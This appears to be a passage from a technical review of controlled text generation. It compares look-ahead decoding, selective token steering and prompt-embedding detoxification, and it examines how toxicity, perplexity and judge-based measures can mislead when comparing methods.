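These measured times are more convincing than a count of runs, but they slightly favour AdaDec, because some of the weaker models fell into long repetitive loops under greedy decoding and AdaDec saved time by avoiding them. The accuracy gains also vary widely. The smallest model gained the most, rising from 9.5% to 30.4% on MBPP+, while most of the models specialised in code gained 1 to 2 points on that benchmark. But AdaDec beat greedy decoding in all 27 combinations of model and benchmark, which is hard to attribute to chance.

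He and colleagues did not test look-ahead at every token, so their results don't show how much the skipped steps would have added. The closest evidence comes from running one model with a lower threshold, which made it look ahead nearly three times as often. It solved three fewer of 164 problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AdaDec scores continuations by the log-probability the model assigns them, without a verifier. This makes code more likely to be correct but can't steer text toward politeness or away from toxicity. A verifier's score could replace the log-probability, but the study doesn't include that version.

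*DeepLook* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to long mathematical reasoning. It tracks the model's confidence over whole segments of text. When a segment's confidence falls in the lowest tenth of recent segments, DeepLook discards that segment, samples 64 alternatives, and ranks them by the model's confidence in what follows. It then finishes the better ones and takes a vote on the answer. DeepLook equalled or beat DeepConf-low, which filters many complete solutions by confidence, in 12 of 16 tests, and generated 87% fewer tokens on average. But DeepConf-low uses a very large number of tokens, and DeepLook still used about 400,000 per problem in one typical test. The token counts also leave out waiting time and the memory needed to hold 64 alternatives. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy advantage disappeared because confident mistakes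 also scored highly.

### Steering only some tokens

One-token adjustment can also skip steps. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts single tokens with a prefix scorer, as Controlled Decoding does, but only where entropy exceeds a threshold.

The scorer is usually as large as the language model, so even one-token adjustment takes substantial compute here. Scoring 10 candidates at every token takes about 11 model runs per token, including the language model's own. Steering only about 20% of tokens lowers the average to about 3 and was enough to match best-of-8 in most tests.

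The reward was usually highest when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more could reduce it. Steering randomly chosen tokens did worse than steering uncertain ones. GPT-4o's ratings also suggest that selective steering loses little, but they give less support to the claim that it improves the text. In five of six comparisons, its average ratings for selective and full steering differed by at most 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. In the sixth, on the helpfulness of Qwen3-4B, selective steering scored 7.69 and full steering 7.18. Each comparison used only 100 prompts.

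Hu and colleagues also measured wall-clock time when they combined selective steering with best-of-N. At matched quality, sampling took 11 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 59 for plain best-of-N, and 9 seconds with Qwen3-4B, compared with 85. The combined method needed about twice as much memory because it also had to hold the scorer. These times do not show an advantage over steering every token.

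Their tests also suggest that the extra computation for look-ahead doesn't guarantee better control. Using Qwen3-1.7B, they compared their scorer, which steered every token, with Transfer Q\*, which scores continuations several tokens long. On harmful requests, the average reward was −6.5 without steering, −4.5 with Transfer Q\* and 16.3 with the trained scorer. On ordinary requests, the figures were 1.8, −2.9 and 5.5, so Transfer Q\* did worse than no steering. The comparison favours the scorer because it learned from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while Transfer Q\* used one with 1.7 billion.

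Predicting the outcome from the language model's internal values takes even less compute. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) trains a probe, a small model that takes those values as input, to score candidates at uncertain tokens without generating any continuations. With up to 64 interventions per solution, accuracy on reasoning problems rose by 4.3 points to 54.5%. The interval for the gain is 0.6 to 8.3 points, so its size is quite uncertain.

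All these triggers have a weakness when used to steer toward a concept, because they measure how unsure the model is about the next token, not whether that token affects the concept. If a model gives an insult a probability of 95% and one other word the remaining 5%, the entropy is only 0.2. With a threshold near 1, which worked best for Hu and colleagues, the program would let the insult through unchecked. They acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects later on. Speculative look-ahead is safer here because its verifier also scores text on which both models agree.

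### A reward estimate inside the model

A separate verifier takes up memory, and the program has to pass text back and forth between two models. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025) avoids this by adding a narrow second channel to every layer of the language model, in effect a built-in prefix scorer. The channel reads the layer's internal values and predicts the reward of the finished reply, so each new token comes with a reward estimate for almost no extra computation. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the channel added 36 million parameters, and the original model could stay unchanged.

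To train the channel, Zhang and colleagues sampled five replies to each prompt and used an existing reward model to pick the best and the worst. The training loss compares the channel's average estimate over all prefixes of the best reply with its average over all prefixes of the worst. A simpler scorer on top of the final layer predicted rewards less accurately, even with 50 million parameters.

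The program builds a small tree as it writes. In the main tests, it wrote two possible 10-token blocks, then two 10-token continuations of each. It kept the block that led to the highest estimate and could reuse that block's continuations in the next round.

The method can increase total work much more than waiting time. With four alternatives at each of three levels, the program writes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 blocks before it keeps the first one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that generating text would still take only three times as long as greedy generation, because the hardware can process each level in parallel. They give no measured times to confirm this, and they warn that copying text between branches slows real programs.

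On three sets of general instructions, look-ahead beat greedy decoding in 79.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Fine-tuning the model with DPO and then decoding greedily won 82.6%, with no extra computation during generation. The two together won 89.4%, and look-ahead won 74.3% when both sides used the fine-tuned model. The reward model that had labelled the training data also judged all these comparisons, so the results show that the search finds text this reward model scores highly, which people may like less.

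Looking further ahead and using shorter blocks both improved the results. Considering more alternatives at each level could make the results worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the reward estimates.

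## Control and fluency compared: the measures and the results

The win rates that Zhang and colleagues report don't show whether look-ahead controls text better than one-token adjustment, or how much of the gain would remain with a different judge. The answers depend on how a study measures control and fluency, and all the common measures can be misleading.

### Measures of control

The simplest measure is the average verifier score of the finished texts, but it doesn't show how the scores are spread. An average toxicity of 0.1 can mean that every text scores 0.1, or that one in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0. Toxicity studies therefore sample several continuations of each prompt and report two other measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation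 that scores 0.5 or more.

Both figures depend on the number of samples. If each continuation independently has a 5% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 14% with 3 samples per prompt, 40% with 10 and 72% with 25. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports two measurements of unsteered GPT-2 Large on the same 1,199 difficult prompts. At least one continuation was toxic for 64% of prompts when 3 were generated nearly greedily, and for 99% when 25 were sampled freely.

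Methods that make text less varied also score better on both figures, even if their text is no less toxic on average. For example, greedy look-ahead that always keeps the highest-scoring token gives the same continuation every time for a prompt, so its toxicity probability is the same with 25 samples as with one.

A method also has an advantage when the verifier that steered it grades its output. Suppose a verifier's score is a text's true quality plus an independent error, and both vary equally from text to text. Keeping the best of 16 samples raises the average score by 2.5 standard deviations of true quality, but only half of that rise is better quality, because the selection favours errors that raise the score as much as it favours good texts. A second verifier with the same accuracy and independent errors would show a rise of about 1.25 standard deviations. In practice, classifiers trained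 on similar data share some errors, so using a second one removes only part of the advantage. Ahmed and colleagues graded SConE only with the classifier that steered it.

Very strong steering can produce text that satisfies a verifier but that readers would reject. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a verifier that checked an answer's tense only by confirming that the wrong tense was absent. A strongly steered model passed by writing in the future tense, but it no longer answered the question.

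### Measures of fluency

Perplexity is low when a reference model can predict the text easily, and repeated text is very easy to predict. Suppose a model generates a 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 30, then repeats it nine times, with a perplexity of 1.1 for each copy. The whole text has a perplexity of about 1.5, far below that of good prose. Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number, detects the repetition, since only 10% of the two-word sequences in this text are distinct.

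In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) found that CTRL, a model trained to follow a label at the start of the text, had the lowest perplexity of the systems they tested on topics, at 18. But only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the others. The settings listed for CTRL mention only a maximum length, so it may have used greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues warn often becomes repetitive.

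Distinct-n has faults of its own. Random words score very well on it, and longer texts score worse because common words recur.

Perplexity can also make good text look terrible. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test, Falcon 40B, a much larger model that only received an instruction, had an average perplexity of 1,911, while a steered GPT-2 had 30. They suggest that perplexity penalises good text that happens to be unusual. Averaging may be another cause: if 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one odd text has 100,000, the average is about 1,020. Lorandi and Belz prefer a measure called SLOR, which works with logarithms and allows for rare words:

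SLOR = (log-probability of the text − sum of its tokens' log-probabilities without context) / number of tokens.

On this measure, Falcon scored 12.7 and the steered GPT-2 scored 12.9, so the huge gap disappeared.

Perplexity also depends on the choice of reference model. Saglam and Kalogerias measured unsteered Llama 3.1 8B at 3.5 and Qwen3-4B at 4.3, using a larger model from the same family as the reference for each. With Qwen3-14B as the reference for both, Llama rose to 4.5 and Qwen fell to 4.1, which reversed their order. They treat the same-family figures as the true ones, but those figures also make GPT-2 Large (4.1) more fluent than Qwen3-4B (4.3), which is hard to believe. It is safer to compare perplexities only between methods that steer the same model, using one reference.

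Human or model judges can assess what these counts miss, but a model judge may reward a text for expressing the concept even when the text is nonsense. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), a judge scored the concept separately from fluency and instruction-following. The study steered Pythia-2.8B by adding a vector to the model's internal values. As the strength rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, while the combined quality score fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, quality was 0.04 and the concept score was still rising. In the same study, prompting kept quality between 1.39 and 1.70 on three open models.

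Judges can notice damage that the counts miss. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) steered the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B and compared its answers to ordinary instructions with unsteered ones:

| Method | Preferred by GPT-5-mini | Preferred by Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 23.0 | 0.91 |
| Prompting | 50.3% | 48.1% | 24.1 | 0.89 |
| Steering at a setting of 0.2 | 39.6% | 42.3% | 27.2 | 0.85 |
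| Steering at full setting | 38.4% | 39.6% | 48.6 | 0.62 |

Reducing the setting reversed most of the damage to perplexity and diversity but hardly changed the judges' preferences. Prompting did almost no harm on any of the four measures.

### Whole curves, at equal computation

Steering harder usually means giving up fluency, so one result at one strength shows little. Saglam and Kalogerias give a full curve for Reward-Augmented Decoding, the one-token method that adds β times a predicted reward to each logit. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on the difficult prompts:

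| Strength β | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 61.7% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 40.4% | 3.7 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 14.1% | 4.5 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 9.8% | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 6.9% | 6.1 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 2.2% | 17.0 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 1.0% | 30.0 |

Up to β = 50, average highest toxicity falls by more than half and perplexity rises by only a quarter. From β = 100 to 500, toxicity falls by another 0.09 while perplexity grows fivefold. A new method with a toxicity of 0.20 and a perplexity of 8 would be worse than β = 75, which achieves slightly lower toxicity with much more fluent text. Comparing the new method only with β = 50 would make it look like an improvement in control.

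Curves from one model may not hold for another. *GAPS* (2026) compared ways of steering internal values at matched levels of toxicity. On Gemma-3 4B, the paper's own variant kept more of the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than the others did. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the methods performed about equally well at most toxicity levels.

Comparisons should also account for computation, because a faster method can generate more samples in the same time. *FastGuide* (2026), which steers diffusion language models with a reward, reports that step-by-step guidance beat best-of-N by 0.6 to 1.0 reward points but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. In that time, best-of-N could have drawn about four times as many samples, which might have closed the gap. Similarly, if look-ahead takes 50 times as much computation as a one-token method, a fair comparison is with the best of about 50 texts from the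 one-token method.

### Twelve systems under equal conditions

Published results rarely allow such comparisons. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* attributes this to differing definitions of concepts and data formats. Lorandi and Belz tried to solve the problem by rerunning the systems themselves. They searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 44 on controlling sentiment, topic or required keywords, but only 10 had both code and trained models available. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others, then added two well-known older systems and two prompted chat models, for a total of twelve.

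Each system continued prompts from four collections, with three random seeds and the settings from its original paper. Three classifiers graded sentiment and three others graded topic. The figures below are the average shares of texts with the wanted property:

| System | Model | How it controls text | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | GPT-2 Medium | Fine-tuning | 92.6% | 84.3% |
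| DisCup | GPT-2 Large | Trained prompt vectors | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL | One-token adjustment | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaMa2 Chat | 70 billion parameters | Plain instruction | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon Instruct | 40 billion parameters | Plain instruction | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | GPT-2 Medium | Adjusted internal values | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| BOLT | GPT-2 Large | Logit biases tuned for each text | 63.6% | – |
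| CAT-PAW | GPT-2 Medium | Adjusted token probabilities | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| DExperts | GPT-2 Large | One-token adjustment | 50.4% | – |
| CTRL | CTRL | Labels learned in training | – | 40.6% |

The other two systems, C BART and Multi CTG, took part only in the tests of keywords and of sentiment and topic together.

None of the twelve used greedy look-ahead. PPLM and CAT-PAW have a horizon length setting, but both ran with it set to 1. BOLT comes closer, because it writes a draft, scores it, adjusts its biases and writes again. In the sentiment test, BOLT took 23 seconds per text and GeDi took 3, although GeDi's texts could be twice as long.

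For six of the systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the original ones on the same prompts:

| System | Task | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
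| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell, and the correlation between the two columns was only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do.

DExperts probably collapsed because its steering was turned off, since the study's list of settings gives its strength, α, as 0.0. Its score is consistent with this. Lorandi and Belz asked for a positive and a negative text from each prompt, so an unsteered model that writes positive text 60% of the time is right in 60% of the positive cases and 40% of the negative ones, or 50% on average. Leaving out DExperts raises the correlation from 0.31 to 0.74. Original scores may therefore be a better guide than the study suggests, although seven pairs are too few to be sure.

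Which method ranks first depends on the sentiment classifier. GeDi scored higher than Prior CTG on two of the three classifiers, by 95.0% to 92.8% and by 97.6% to 92.8%. On the third, GeDi scored 81.0% and Prior CTG 92.3%, which put Prior CTG first on average. The third classifier came from the paper that introduced Prior CTG. It recognised only 73% of positive reviews in a test on human-written text, so some of GeDi's apparent failures may be classifier errors.

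The topic scores are less comparable than they look. PPLM and CAT-PAW could handle only the science and technology topic, the easiest of the four for every system. GeDi learned its topics from the same news collection as the classifiers, while the chat models had to infer what "World" meant as a topic.

This was also a weak test of prompting. The instructions were one sentence long, and adding two examples made the sentiment results worse, likely partly because the example of positive text was a neutral sentence about the Moon's interior. Even so, LLaMa2, a 2023 model, came within two points of the best sentiment score with the instruction alone. It was about 50 to 200 times as large as the models in the specialised systems, so the effect of prompting can't be separated from that of size.

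When a method controls two properties at once, its score can depend a lot on how success is defined. Prior CTG produced the right sentiment in 85.5% of texts and the right topic in 64.9%. Papers usually report the average of these figures, 75.2%, but only 53.9% of the texts had both the right sentiment and the right topic.

The study used no human judges. It limited DExperts and DisCup to 20 tokens, most GPT-2 systems to 50, and GeDi and the chat models to 100, so differences in diversity and running time partly reflect text length.

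### Detoxifying text by adjusting the prompt's embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, judges whole continuations, as look-ahead does, but leaves the choice of tokens alone. It alters the embeddings of the prompt's tokens:

1. The program makes 8 or 16 copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds small random noise to each.
2. The model writes 20 tokens after the original and after each copy, and Google's Perspective API scores their toxicity.
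3. The program estimates the direction in which toxicity rises and moves the embeddings a fixed distance the opposite way.
4. The model writes a new continuation. If it scores below 0.5, the program stops. Otherwise it repeats the process, up to ten times.

With X for the embeddings, U for the random noise, μ for its size and Φ for the toxicity of the continuation, the estimated direction is the average over all copies of

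U × (Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ.

The average moves toward noise that made the text more toxic and away from noise that made it less toxic. The changes are so small that the nearest token to each altered embedding is still the original one. The method needs no training or access to the logits, but the model must accept embeddings as input, so the method cannot be used through a service that accepts only text.

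Saglam and Kalogerias reran all the rival methods and scored their outputs with the same version of the Perspective API. These results are for GPT-2 Large on the difficult prompts, with three nearly greedy continuations per prompt. SASA is a one-token method that takes its scores from the language model's internal values.

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity |
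|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.59 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.58 | 62.1% | 4.2 |
| DExperts | 0.53 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.30 | 25.0% | 7.5 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, β = 50 | 0.21 | 12.0% | 5.5 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, β = 100 | 0.13 | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.16 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

At a perplexity of 5.5, TIDE's output was less toxic than Reward-Augmented Decoding's. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 0.18 at a perplexity of 5.2, which is close to the toxicity-perplexity curve for Reward-Augmented Decoding. The gap was largest on Qwen3-4B, where TIDE lowered toxicity to 0.14 without raising perplexity, while Reward-Augmented Decoding at its weakest setting lowered it only to 0.28.

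The share of prompts with a toxic output is biased toward TIDE, because TIDE stops once the Perspective API scores a continuation below 0.5, and the measure counts continuations that the same API scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that their method has access to the grader, so they regraded the texts with another classifier, Detoxify. TIDE's average highest toxicity was then lower than that of Reward-Augmented Decoding at the closest perplexity on all four models: 0.114 against 0.121 on GPT-2, 0.123 against 0.127 on Llama, 0.112 against 0.145 on Gemma 2-2B, and 0.091 against 0.237 on Qwen. TIDE's lead shrank from 25% to 6% on GPT-2 but remained large on Qwen.

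The comparison also doesn't hold computation equal. TIDE averaged 2.9 to 9.0 seconds per prompt, while Reward-Augmented Decoding averaged 0.6 to 1.2. Based on the number of copies and repetitions, TIDE scored about 29 continuations per prompt on GPT-2 and 54 on Llama. The study doesn't include best-of-N with the same API, which could have chosen among as many texts.

DExperts and SASA hardly worked in this test. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute SASA's failure to nearly greedy sampling, which gives the top token so much of the probability that small adjustments can't displace it. Reward-Augmented Decoding worked well under the same conditions, so not all methods that adjust one token at a time have this weakness.

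With free sampling and 25 continuations, TIDE needed eight times as many model runs per step to average out the randomness. With these settings on GPT-2, it had lower toxicity than Reward-Augmented Decoding at β = 100 (0.32 against 0.37) but higher perplexity (14.0 against 12.2). No prompt had a toxic output under TIDE. The simplest explanation is that the program applied its stopping test to every continuation it reported.

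The four models had between 774 million and 8 billion parameters and no safety training. The study did not test prompting, which would have been a weak baseline for such models. Its results therefore have little bearing on chat models that already follow instructions.

### The missing comparison

A search of the literature found no study that compares greedy look-ahead over several tokens with a one-token method designed for unfinished text while keeping the language model, concept and verifier the same. Wan and colleagues' test on summaries came closest, but its verifier put scoring without a continuation at a disadvantage. Every continuation also ran to the end of the summary, so the test can't show the effect of look-ahead length.

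*Transfer Q Star* (2024) scores continuations written by a model that has already been aligned with a reward. It reports up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding, and a GPT-4 judge rated it better or equal in up to 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it shows only that the method lost a third of the time. The continuations also came from a better-aligned model, so the gain may come more from that model than from the look-ahead. He et al. used the right form of greedy look-ahead but scored it by the model's own probabilities. The tests of speculative look-ahead did not include a one-token steering method.

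*On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) offers a pattern for the missing experiment, although it has no verifier. Its algorithm ranks each partial text by its log-probability plus the highest score that the next d tokens could add. A horizon of zero gives ordinary beam search, and a horizon as long as the text gives exhaustive search, so d is the only thing that changes. With a verifier, the corresponding rule would be

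new p(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) × (verifier's score of x, v and d greedy tokens)^strength.

At d = 0, this is one-token adjustment. Testing horizons of, for example, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens with the same candidates, verifier and selection method would show what each extension adds.

The experiment would also need a prefix scorer trained on the model's own texts, with labels from the same verifier. Without it, the d = 0 case would only repeat the disadvantage in Wan and colleagues' test. The experiment could start with just two concepts, avoiding toxicity and introducing a topic the model rarely mentions. The baselines should include plain prompting, alone and combined with each method, on at least one current chat model.

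Comparisons should run each method at several steering strengths and use texts of equal length. Classifiers not used for steering should measure control, and human readers should check a sample. The one-token methods should also generate as many complete texts as they can with the computation look-ahead uses, then choose among them. With about 2,000 prompts per method, the difference between 2% and 3% toxic outputs would be roughly two standard errors.

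If the prefix scorer matched look-ahead in such a test, the main reason to use look-ahead would be to avoid training a scorer for each concept. If look-ahead did better with the same amount of computation, the results for each horizon would show how many tokens ahead it needs to look.
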